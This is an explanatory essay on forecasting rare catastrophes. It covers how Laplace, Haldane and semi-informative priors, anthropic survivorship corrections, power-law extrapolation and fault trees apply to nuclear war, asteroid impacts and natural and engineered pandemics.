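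That figure is roughly in line with more detailed estimates. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, combined several perspectives on the question and estimated the risk of nuclear war in general at about 1.1% a year, or about 42% over 50 years if the rate stays constant. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because anyone making such an estimate already knows that there has been no nuclear war since 1950.

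A more basic reason for doubt is that Laplace's prior implies that, at the start of 1950, the chance of a nuclear exchange within the year was 50%, and the chance of one by the end of the decade was 10/11. Hardly anyone would have accepted those odds, even then. The 76 years without an exchange correct most of this pessimism, but not all of it.

If the chance of nuclear war were 10% a year, the chance of going 76 years without one would be about 1 in 3,000, so the record is very strong evidence against a rate that high. At 1% a year the chance is 47%, and at 0.1% it is 93%, a likelihood ratio of only 2. Yet over 50 years, a rate of 1% means a 39% risk of nuclear war, and a rate of 0.1% means a 5% risk. The record is weak evidence for choosing between these two rates, so the choice depends mostly on the prior.

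A related complaint is that Laplace's prior gives no weight to the possibility that the event will never happen. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a remedy that Haldane, a British scientist, proposed in 1932. He put half of the prior probability on "never" and spread the other half evenly over all values of $p$, as Laplace had. After 76 years without a nuclear exchange, "never" has a probability of 77/78, and the chance of an exchange in the next 50 years is 0.5%, compared with 39% under Laplace's prior. Even if "never" starts at only 10%, it reaches about 90% after those 76 years. Laplace's prior gave such a long record without an exchange only a 1/77 chance, so nearly any hypothesis that makes an exchange less likely fits the record much better.

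Haldane's rule makes sense for a mathematical conjecture that might be true without exception. It is hard to defend for nuclear war, since several states keep weapons ready to launch and no law of nature prevents their use. But a very low rate isn't ridiculous, and it would predict 76 years without a nuclear war almost as well as a rate of zero. What we know about deterrence could justify raising the odds of peace, just as astronomy justified Laplace's higher odds for the sunrise, but the near misses of the Cold War are a reason to lower them. On balance, 39% seems too high to adopt on this rule alone, though not high enough to dismiss.

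### Semi-informative priors

The obvious repair is to start from a more sensible prior. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed a general way to do this while working on when AI might match human abilities, but the method applies to any event that hasn't happened yet. The forecaster chooses four things:

- **The start of the record.** This is the date from which the event was a serious possibility.
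- **The trial.** It can be a year, a crisis or a unit of effort.
- **The first-trial probability.** This is the chance that someone would reasonably have given to the event in the first trial, before seeing any of the record.
- **The number of virtual successes.** This is the number of imaginary events in the prior, and it controls how fast the estimate falls as quiet trials accumulate.

If the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there are $v$ virtual successes, then after $n$ trials without the event its chance in the next trial is

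$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case with $N = 2$ and $v = 1$, and the Jeffreys version has $N = 2$ and $v = 0.5$. Both start from a 50% chance of success in the first trial. Davidson considers this the main fault of Laplace's rule for ambitious technologies, and recommends estimating the first-trial probability from several reference classes, weighted by relevance.

For nuclear war, a forecaster might look at how often great powers had fought each other before 1950 and guess how many of those wars would have gone nuclear. Suppose this led to a first-trial probability of 1/100. With one virtual success, that is the view of someone in 1950 who thought there was an even chance of a nuclear exchange by the end of 2048. After 76 quiet years, the estimate is 1/176, or 0.57% a year, and 22% over the next 50 years. The table compares this with the other approaches. (The two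 first-trial probabilities are illustrations, not findings.)

| Prior and record | Next year | Next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, 76 years | 1.3% | 39% |
| Laplace, 912 months | 1.3% | 40% |
| Laplace, 34 years from 1992 | 2.8% | 59% |
| Jeffreys, 76 years | 0.65% | 22% |
| First-trial probability 1/100, 76 years | 0.57% | 22% |
| First-trial probability 1/1,000, 76 years | 0.09% | 4% |
| Haldane, half on "never", 76 years | 0.02% | 0.5% |

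Someone who can't decide between priors can use several and update the weight on each as evidence comes in. Suppose a forecaster in 1950 gave equal weight to three priors, with first-trial probabilities of 1/2 (Laplace's prior), 1/100 and 1/1,000. The chances of 76 years without the event under these priors are about 1%, 57% and 93%. By Bayes' rule, the weight on Laplace's prior falls from a third to under 1%, and the combined risk for the next 50 years is about 11%.

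Winkler and colleagues show how much a prior of this kind can matter in medicine. An older X-ray contrast agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent had one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's rate, while a prior centered on the old agent's rate gives an estimate of 0.022%. That prior is well founded because the two agents do the same job and doctors had given the old one to many people.

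Unprecedented risks rarely have such a close analogue. Davidson acknowledges this, calling his own arguments from reference classes fairly weak, and thinks reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The method also assumes a constant chance per trial and leaves out any evidence about how close the event has come. When the first-trial probability is low, years without the event hardly change the estimate. Starting from 1/1,000, the 76 years lower the annual estimate only from 0.1% to 0.093%. The estimate still depends on the prior, but forecasters have to state a first-trial probability that others can dispute, which is an improvement over starting from a 50% that nobody believes.

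### The chance of a new kind of event

A forecaster may have a long list of past events and worry that the next one will be of a new kind. Alan Turing worked out a way to estimate the chance of this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of events.

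Suppose an analyst sorts 50 false alarms of nuclear attack by cause. (The numbers are invented.) Faulty sensors account for 20, human error for 15 and communications failures for 9. The other six each had a cause that appears only once, such as a flock of birds or a scientific rocket. The estimated chance that the next false alarm will have a cause not on the list is then 6/50, or 12%.

To see why this works, we can hide each alarm in turn and check whether its cause appears among the other 49. It will be missing only for the six alarms whose causes occurred once. If the next alarm arises in the same way as the previous 50, its cause should be new about 6 times in 50. At the old pace of 50 alarms in 76 years, a new type of false alarm would occur about once every 13 years.

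This estimates only a small part of the probability that forecasters set aside for "something else". The result depends on how finely the analyst sorts the alarms, and someone who grouped the six odd cases as "other" would get zero. It doesn't measure how dangerous a new type of alarm would be. The method also needs past events, so it can help with surprising causes of a false alarm but not with the probability of a first nuclear war.

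### Records that only survivors can read

For human extinction, a clean record isn't obviously good news, because nobody could ever look back at a record with an extinction in it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this limit on what we can observe makes natural catastrophes look rarer than they are. The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that we couldn't have observed because they would have prevented us from existing.

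Ćirković and colleagues' simplest example concerns a giant volcanic eruption. Suppose the chance of one in a given period is 50%, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. An estimate based on the survivors' records would therefore be too low by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

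They apply this mainly to asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. The bias is strongest when estimates come from traces left on Earth. Astronomers can count asteroids directly, which avoids much of the bias.

### How low the natural risk must be

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of human history to put an upper bound on the combined risk from all natural causes, including ones that nobody has thought of. The reasoning is the same as in the rule of three. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true chance is almost certainly lower. If the annual chance were 1 in 87,000, the probability would be one in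 ten, so this bound is less certain. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the less certain bound to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century.

They then checked whether survivorship could have misled them. If a species needs a long time to develop language and science, anyone able to do this calculation was bound to find a long history behind them. In their first model, the step to becoming scientific observers happens by chance, with the same probability each year. Even if that step is extremely slow on average, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, because under a high extinction rate most of the species that survived long enough to take the step would have taken it unusually early and would find a short history behind them.

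The bounds no longer hold if observers can only appear after a fixed time close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. They also stress that the bounds cover only dangers our ancestors faced too, which excludes nuclear war.

### Objections to the anthropic shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. He asks us to imagine Jack, who lives on Earth and studies its record of eruptions, and Jill, who studies the same record from Mars. Martians face no risk of extinction, so Jill would exist whatever had happened on Earth. She can treat the record like a series of coin flips and take the observed frequency as her estimate. Jack has the same facts, except that he couldn't have seen a fatal eruption in the record. Thomas holds that Jack should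 still make the same estimate, because what matters is the evidence someone has, not the evidence they might have had.

If that is right, something must be wrong with the factor of 5.5. Thomas argues that the calculation leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Suppose people have survived eleven periods, one of which had an eruption, and the true chance of an eruption per period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Among planets where people survived all eleven periods, a record with exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1/2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But people are about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if the chance is 1/11. Combined, the evidence favors 1/11, the frequency in the record, by about 72 to 1.

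Thomas makes the same criticism of the survivorship check by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Their adjusted calculation takes it as given that humans lasted long enough to become observers, although this fact is evidence of a low extinction rate. Counting it as evidence restores the original bounds, even in the fixed-time model.

This seems convincing to me as an account of what the evidence supports, but it relies on an assumption that philosophers dispute.

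If someone who doesn't know which person in the world they are learns that they are Jack, they should favor worlds with few people, because any given person is more likely to be Jack in a small population than in a large one. Deadly eruptions affect how many people ever live, so it matters whether people should match their beliefs to the known chances before or after learning who they are. Thomas says they should do so after, because otherwise ordinary reasoning about coin flips would depend on how many people each flip brings into existence.

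*A Pin and a Balloon* still accepts the anthropic shadow, but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. The greater danger, according to the paper, is that a natural catastrophe may be overdue, so that a small human action could set it off.

The dispute makes little difference for nuclear war, because most nuclear exchanges would leave people alive to record them. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving one, the formula that gave a factor of 5.5 for the eruption would give about 1.06, a much smaller effect than the differences between the priors in the table.

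## Extrapolating from small events to large ones: asteroids and pandemics

Nobody has seen an asteroid a kilometer across hit the Earth, but people have recorded many smaller impacts. Impacts become rarer with size in a regular way, so a forecaster who can find the curve that relates size to frequency can extend it to sizes that nobody has observed. Laplace's rule would instead estimate the rate of kilometer-wide asteroid impacts from the number of years without one, without using the record of smaller impacts.

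### The power law

The usual choice of curve is a power law. If $N(x)$ is the number of events per year of size $x$ or larger, and $x_0$ is a size common enough to count, then

$$N(x) = N(x_0)\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line, and the exponent $\alpha$ is its steepness. Extrapolating means extending the line past the last data point, and the result depends heavily on the exponent. The table shows how many times rarer the larger events are.

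| Exponent | 10 times larger | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 126 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With an exponent below 1, events ten times larger are less than ten times rarer, so the large events do more harm in total than the small ones. Averages of past losses are then a poor predictor of future losses, because most of the harm comes from a few extreme events that a short record may not include.

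Forecasters estimate the exponent from the events they have, with a standard error of roughly $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$. With 25 events and an exponent of 0.7, the standard error is 0.14. An error of that size in either direction changes the estimated rate of events 1,000 times larger by a factor of 2.6, and of events a million times larger by a factor of 7. These figures assume that the power law is correct, but the true curve may bend beyond the data, or the large events may come from a different process.

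### From craters to a threshold for catastrophe

Asteroid impacts are the best case for this method. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, took their rates mainly from the Moon, whose dark lava plains have accumulated craters for about 3 billion years. Dividing the number of craters of each size by the age of the surface gives an average rate, which they converted to a rate for the Earth. The Moon also avoids much of the survivorship problem, since a large impact there wouldn't have prevented humans from evolving. Astronomers can separately estimate the Earth's rate from how many asteroids cross its orbit and how often each should hit. The two methods agreed well for objects more than about 100 meters across.

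An impact with the energy of the Hiroshima bomb happens about once a year, but the object nearly always breaks up high in the atmosphere and does no damage. The explosion over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 had the energy of 10 to 20 megatons of TNT and felled about 100,000 hectares of forest. Morrison and colleagues expected an explosion of that size every few centuries.

Morrison and colleagues then had to decide how large an impact would have to be to kill more than a quarter of humanity, their definition of a global catastrophe. The main danger is dust. An impact on land of around 100,000 megatons would throw up enough fine dust to affect the climate about as much as a very large volcanic eruption. At a million megatons, less than 1% of sunlight would get through. Few countries store a year's supply of food, so a global crop failure could starve a large share of the world's people. They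 set the threshold at 500,000 megatons, the energy of an impact by a stony asteroid a little over 1.5 kilometers across. According to the curve, an impact of this size happens about once every 500,000 years.

If a 15-megaton impact happens every 300 years and a 500,000-megaton one every 500,000 years, then an impact with 33,000 times the energy is about 1,700 times rarer, which implies an exponent of about 0.7. With the same exponent, an impact of 100 million megatons, the minimum energy of the one associated with the extinction of the dinosaurs, would happen about every 20 million years. Geologists have found one such impact from the last 65 million years, which is fewer than this rate predicts but compatible with it.

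The threshold is much less certain than the curve. Morrison and colleagues thought it could be ten times higher or lower in energy. With an exponent of 0.7, the interval between catastrophes could then be anywhere from 100,000 to 2.5 million years. *Risk to Civilization* reports that some participants at a 1981 NASA workshop tentatively put the annual risk to civilization at 1 in 100,000, which is at the edge of this range. Counting more craters wouldn't narrow the range much, because the uncertainty is mostly about dust, harvests and how well societies would cope.

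Chapman and Morrison published a similar analysis in *Nature* in 1994, with a threshold of about 1.5 kilometers. They compared the chance of dying in an impact with the chance of dying in a tornado or a fireworks accident. If a catastrophic impact happens once every 500,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity, a person's risk is about 1 in 2 million a year, or 1 in 28,000 over a 71-year lifetime. Nearly all of that risk comes from an event that has never happened in recorded history.

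### Replacing a rate with a catalogue

Using a rate treats impacts as random, but an asteroid's path is close to fixed, so astronomers can look for any that will hit in the next few decades. By the end of 1992 they had catalogued 163 asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, including fewer than 10% of those around a kilometer across. By January 2026 they knew of 40,529 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 larger than a kilometer, with an estimated 50 still to find.

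Astronomers estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered by working out what fraction of each kind a survey should have caught, given the asteroids' brightness and orbits, and scaling up the count. The estimate could be too low if every survey had missed a whole population. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, think this is unlikely, because estimates of the impact rate have stayed broadly similar since the 1950s while the number of discoveries has grown enormously. They make a partial exception for objects from outside the solar system, of which astronomers have found only a handful.

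No known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, so the risk now comes from the unknown ones. If about 95% of the asteroids over a kilometer are known and harmless, an annual risk of 1 in 500,000 falls to roughly 1 in 9 million. The estimate falls because astronomers know more about today's asteroids, even though the long-run impact rate is the same.

Morrison and colleagues estimated that comets from the outer solar system hit Earth less than a quarter as often as asteroids of the same energy, which made these comets a minor concern in 1993. But they spend most of their time too far away to catalogue. If they hit at a tenth of the original asteroid rate, they would now pose about twice as much risk as the undiscovered large asteroids.

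The catalogue is much less complete for smaller asteroids that could devastate a region. A US law required NASA to find 90% of those over 140 meters by 2020, but by August 2025 it had found 11,373, with about 14,000 left to find. In February 2026, NASA's planetary defense officer said NASA had found about 40% of them, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

For these asteroids the rate still matters. Nugent and colleagues simulated 5 million of them for 150 years and found that three hit the Earth, a chance of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. Multiplying by an estimated population of 22,800 gives 0.009% a year, or one impact every 11,000 years. They checked how the answer would change with two hits or four, but this understates the uncertainty. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true average time between impacts could be from about 3,700 to 53,000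 years. Two recent studies that they cite both give 25,000 years, well inside that range.

### Why the odds for 2024 YR4 rose before they fell

When astronomers find a new asteroid, they often can't tell at first whether it will miss. Automated systems soon flagged a small chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 meters wide, would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. According to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025), NASA's estimate of the probability rose from 1.2% to 2.3%, then 2.6%, and reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025. It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after that, and 0.005% by 23 February. The peak was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

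ESA (2025) had called the rise "an expected result" of learning more about the orbit. To see why in a simplified case, suppose early observations place the asteroid, on the day of the possible impact, somewhere along a line a million kilometers long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide and lies on that line, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. New observations then narrow the line to 400,000 kilometers. If the Earth is still on the line, it covers a larger share of it, and the chance rises to 3.2%. Otherwise, the chance drops to zero.

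The rise in February did not mean that the probability would keep rising. A correct probability equals the average of the values it might take after the next observations, weighted by their likelihood. In the example, the shorter line had a 40% chance of including the Earth, and 40% of 3.2% is the original 1.3%. If the next observations narrow the line to 100,000 kilometers, there is a 25% chance that the probability rises to about 13% and a 75% chance that it falls to zero. After a rise, the probability is therefore more likely to fall than to rise again, even though the risk is higher than it was before.

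The 3.1% forecast was therefore not mistaken. If astronomers' probabilities are well calibrated, about one in 32 asteroids that reach 3.1% will hit. The only comparable case was Apophis, a much larger asteroid that briefly reached 2.7% in 2004. With probabilities this low, we should have expected both to miss.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts estimates of existential risk from asteroids. It argues that these work because impacts are purely physical and there are thousands of smaller ones to extrapolate from, and that the method doesn't carry over to other existential risks. Even for asteroids, extrapolation works better for estimating how often impacts of a given size occur than for estimating how large one must be to cause an existential catastrophe. Pandemics are harder to extrapolate. They also leave a long record of smaller events, but people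 influence both how often they start and how far they spread.

### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected data on 476 epidemics from 1600 onwards and fitted their curve to the 395 that occurred before the end of 1945. They had death tolls for 182 of these, knew that another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and had only dates for the remaining 105, which they assumed were small. They defined an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The most intense epidemic in the data was the influenza of 1918 to 1920, which killed about 5.7 people per thousand per year.

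The intensities closely fitted a curve that becomes a power law for large events, with an exponent of 0.71. Marani and colleagues assumed that this curve stays the same over time but let the number of new epidemics vary, because it had changed ninefold over the period. The risk in a given year then depends on how many epidemics start and on the chance that each becomes extreme. By their curve, about 1 epidemic in 290 reaches the intensity of 1918. At the 2000 to 2019 rate of roughly seven new epidemics a decade, that would happen once every 400 years. Around 1918, when new epidemics were more frequent, the interval was 91 years.

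Marani and colleagues also estimated that an epidemic of COVID-19's observed intensity, 0.33 deaths per thousand people per year, should occur once every 59 years. But governments had closed schools and borders to slow COVID-19, and some modeling suggested that without such measures it would have killed up to eight times as many people in certain countries. An epidemic of that greater intensity should occur about every 209 years, which implies a 38% chance of one in a century. If new diseases emerge three times as often in coming decades, which the team thinks environmental change could cause, the chance rises to 76%.

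These estimates stay within the range of the data, but in a conference abstract the same year, Marani and colleagues extrapolated beyond it. They estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity should happen at least once every 12,000 years if a vaccine takes a year to arrive. Killing half the world in a year would take almost 90 times the intensity of 1918. With an exponent of 0.71, an event that size is about 24 times rarer than a repeat of 1918, or roughly one every 10,000 years. If the curve steepened to an exponent of 1 beyond 1918, the interval would be 35,000 years, and with an exponent of 1.5 it would be over 300,000. The data can't rule out a steeper curve because they don't extend beyond the intensity of 1918.

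A rate of one event in 12,000 years implies about a 0.6% chance of one by 2100. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance to a natural pandemic that killed only a tenth of humanity. They may have underestimated the risk, but it seems more likely that the curve overestimates it at its far end.

### How heavy is the tail?

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that had each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which was then a few months old. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Four events (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS) account for about four-fifths of the deaths.

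When the true average is finite, the largest event in a record should make up a shrinking share of the total as cases accumulate. Cirillo and Taleb found no sign of this in the epidemics. They fitted a curve to those that had killed more than about 200,000 people and got an exponent of about 0.62. A power law with an exponent below 1 has an infinite average, but the average death toll can't literally be infinite, because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive.

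To deal with this, they stretched the scale of death tolls so that the world's population of 7.7 billion moved to infinity, while the recorded tolls hardly changed. They fitted the curve on the stretched scale and converted the result back. The average toll for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths was 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the record. They call this the "shadow mean" because it accounts for possible disasters that haven't happened yet. The method belongs to extreme value theory, which Dutch engineers had used to set the height of dykes from records of past sea levels.

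Cirillo and Taleb knew that the death tolls were unreliable, so they made 10,000 copies of the data with every toll changed at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 with one to seven epidemics missing. The average still appeared to be infinite in both sets. They concluded that it makes no sense to compare deaths from pandemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, as people often did in early 2020. Unlike past road deaths, which are a good guide to next year's, a quiet decade for epidemics is a poor guide to the next one.

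Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fitted them as well as a power law did. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. It looks much like a power law over a wide range, but its exponent slowly increases with size, so the largest events are rarer than under a power law. When Corral generated artificial epidemics from a log-normal distribution, they passed the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a power law.

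Under his fitted power law, an event with 137 million deaths, about the toll of the Black Death, is 2.7 times as likely as under his fitted log-normal. An event with 4 billion deaths is about 15 times as likely. The estimates differ this much even though the data on recorded epidemics cannot distinguish between the two curves.

The power laws also differ from one another. The last column shows how many times rarer an epidemic becomes if it is 1,000 times larger.

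| Power law fitted by | Data | Exponent | Times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corral | 43 epidemics above 33,000 deaths | 0.34 | 11 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | about 25 epidemics above 200,000 deaths | 0.62 | 71 |
| Marani and colleagues | 395 epidemics, by intensity | 0.71 | 135 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Marani and colleagues measured deaths per year as a share of population and the others used total deaths. Still, the first two rows come from the same list of epidemics. A log-normal distribution would explain why the exponent is higher when the analysis includes only larger events.

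Cirillo and Taleb are right that the risk lies mostly in the extremes. This also holds for the log-normal curve in Corral's reply, which is very wide and has averages dominated by the largest events. But the reply does undermine confidence in any particular number for an event that kills billions.

### Why this record is weaker than the Moon's

Historians' estimates of the Black Death range from 75 to 200 million deaths, and those of the 1918 influenza from 17 to 100 million. Random errors in these estimates matter less than the epidemics that nobody recorded. Corral points out that the list contains only one event between 735 and 1485, the Black Death itself, and about one every two years since 2000. Other epidemics surely occurred in those seven centuries. Removing events at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct for the missing ones, because chroniclers were more likely to record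 large epidemics than small ones.

This could bias Marani and colleagues' estimate upwards. If seventeenth-century records omit many small epidemics, the curve will overstate the share that become extreme. Applying that share to a modern count, which includes far more small epidemics, then overstates the risk. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that reporting has changed but hold that their recent rates are unaffected. This seems right for the number of recent epidemics, but not necessarily for the curve they multiply it by.

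The conditions that affect epidemics have also changed. Marani and colleagues left out every epidemic after 1945 to study diseases that spread without vaccines or effective treatments. Their 400-year estimate is therefore the time between epidemics as severe as 1918's if medicine had not advanced. Antibiotics and vaccines should make the real gap longer, while air travel and larger cities could make it shorter. Their 95% interval of 332 to 489 years doesn't include this uncertainty, because they calculated it by varying the historical death tolls by up to 50%.

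Even the choice of units is open to dispute. The Plague of Justinian killed perhaps 62 million people when the world had 213 million. Scaled to today's population, that is over 2 billion deaths. Corral asks why deaths should be scaled by the population of the world rather than the population of the region where the disease was spreading, since for most of history a disease could not reach further than that.

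### Engineered pathogens

Better records would reduce some of these problems, but they would still describe natural diseases. Evolution tends to limit how dangerous those become, because a disease that kills its hosts quickly often has less chance to spread. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, note that the worst traits occur in separate diseases. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and the 1918 influenza reached almost every human community. No known disease combines the worst levels of lethality, spread and resistance to treatment, but someone designing a pathogen could try to. The Soviet weapons program developed agents more virulent and harder to treat than natural ones.

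The natural record, however long, therefore can't put an upper limit on this risk. The low upper limit on natural extinction risk implied by 200,000 years of human survival doesn't apply either, because for nearly all of that time nobody could engineer a pathogen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the probability of human extinction in several other ways, and warned that the results were initial guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

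One way to estimate the risk of extinction from a pandemic is to ask people. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one. People who attend such a conference probably worry about these risks more than most.

Another estimate started from laboratory accidents. In a risk assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that American research on dangerous influenza strains would accidentally cause a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse, which gives an annual risk of between 1.6 in 100 million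 and 8 in 10 million. They call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary", and the result is directly proportional to it.

They also extrapolated from past violence with a power law. Earlier research had found an exponent of about 0.5 for terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons, so the share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is $(5 \times 10^9)^{-0.5}$, or about 1 in 70,000. If there is one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, the annual risk is 1.4 in a million. For wars, the exponent was 0.41. They assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would cause the deaths in the worst wars, and the same 10% chance of extinction. The annual risk is then 5 in 10 million.

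This is a much longer extrapolation than any of those for asteroids or natural epidemics. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, and they killed five people. Reaching 5 billion deaths means extending the line by a factor of a billion, and using an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would make the answer nine times lower. More importantly, the line treats two different kinds of event as one. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so the size of an attack depends on how much the attacker can make and spread. A contagious pathogen multiplies by itself, and the frequency of small anthrax attacks doesn't determine how often someone will release one.

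| Route | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| War, by power law | 0.005% |
| Terrorism, by power law | 0.014% |
| Survey, engineered pandemic by 2100 | 2% |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest, partly because the estimates cover different dangers. Laboratory research, war and terrorism are largely separate sources of risk, so it makes more sense to add their estimates than to treat them as competing answers to one question. But the survey figure is still some 70 times higher than their sum, which is at most about 0.03%.

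The gap resembles the hundredfold gap between the estimates of superforecasters and biological risk specialists in the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' 0.01% is close to the figure one gets by extrapolating from past violence and accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie deliberately kept their calculations conservative by extrapolating this way, but they thought the main source of future risk was technology that makes advanced biological weapons much cheaper and easier to build, which the historical data leave out.

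## Breaking an event into steps: nuclear war

There have been no small nuclear exchanges to extrapolate from. But a nuclear war would probably begin with something that has happened before, such as a border clash or a radar error, and then escalate in stages. A forecaster can estimate how often the first stage happens, how often it leads to the second, and so on, and then multiply the estimates. Historical records help with the early stages, but the later ones still need judgment.

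### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers use two kinds of diagram to break an event into steps. One of them, the event tree, starts with something going wrong and works forward. Each branch has a conditional probability, which is the probability of taking that branch given everything that has already happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end.

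A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose a country would launch missiles by mistake only if its satellites gave a false warning of attack and its radars failed to correct it. If the satellites give a false warning once in ten years, and the radars fail to correct it one time in a hundred, the chance of a mistaken launch is 10% × 1%, or 0.1% a year. If there is also a 0.05% chance each year that hackers fake both signals, the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets 0.15%. Probabilities multiply when several faults must all occur and, if they are small, add when any one fault is enough.

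*Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) divides the path to nuclear war into peace, crisis, conflict and nuclear use. India and Pakistan reached the conflict stage in 2025, when they fought the first large air battle between nuclear-armed states. The table uses invented numbers for each step.

| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crises per year | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
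| Chance that a crisis leads to fighting | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that fighting leads to a nuclear exchange | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Chance of a nuclear exchange per year | 0.005% | 0.1% | 2% |

The bottom row multiplies each column, and its ends are 400 times apart. That exaggerates the uncertainty if the three errors are independent, since all three guesses are unlikely to be far too low at once. The first two guesses could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction and the third by a factor of 5. If these are 90% ranges, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product could be off by a factor of

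$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 5)^2} \approx 6.6$$

This gives a 90% range of 0.015% to 0.66% a year. Knowing the first two figures exactly would only narrow the range to between 0.02% and 0.5%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, for which there are hardly any data. The errors may not be independent. Someone who overestimates how cautious leaders are will probably make the same mistake at every step, in which case the range is closer to the one in the table.

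### Models of how a nuclear war could start

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published what appears to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. His course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* explains it step by step. He considered only wars that start with a crisis over Cuba:

- Between 1960 and 2010 he found three events that could have set off such a crisis, or 6% a year. One was the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, which preceded the crisis of 1962.
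- One of the three led to a major crisis, so he used a probability of 1/3. That makes 2% a year.
- He gave such a crisis a 10 to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, which makes 0.2 to 1% a year.
- He gave the first use a 10 to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. The final estimate is 0.02 to 0.5% a year.

Hellman calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that doesn't involve Cuba. The range is too narrow for Cuban crises alone, because he used ranges for the last two steps but a single figure for the first two. One crisis in 50 years is compatible with annual rates from about 0.05% to 11% (a standard 95% interval).

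A war could also start by mistake. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models the chance that the United States or Russia would take a false alarm for an attack and launch in response. It uses fault trees and treats alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. If each has a chance $q$ of leading to a launch, the probability of at least one mistaken launch in a year is $1 - e^{-\lambda q}$.

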